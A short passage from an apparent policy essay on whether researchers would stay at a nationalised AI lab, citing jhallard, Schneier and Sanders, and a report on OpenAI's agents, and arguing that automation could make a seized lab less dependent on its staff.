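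How many researchers left would depend heavily on what other jobs they could get, so a nationalisation that could fail during a boom could keep most of its staff after a crash. In jhallard's story, one company is under pressure while rich competitors wait to hire its researchers. Schneier and Sanders propose a takeover only after investors have given up on OpenAI and Anthropic. There would then be fewer well-paid jobs elsewhere, though Google and foreign developers might still be hiring, and a public salary would look better than it does in 2026.

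Automation could weaken the researchers' position further, as jhallard acknowledges. A company that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers is hard to coerce, but one that needs 15 executives and many AI systems would be easier for a government to manage. Mink reports that OpenAI's agents already ran for 3.1 workdays for every day a person worked. Running time is a poor measure of how many people could leave without harm, because someone still has to choose the experiments and recognise a bad result. If AI systems learn to do that too, a seized laboratory might keep working after many of its researchers had left, and BAAI's history would be a much poorer guide to what would happen.
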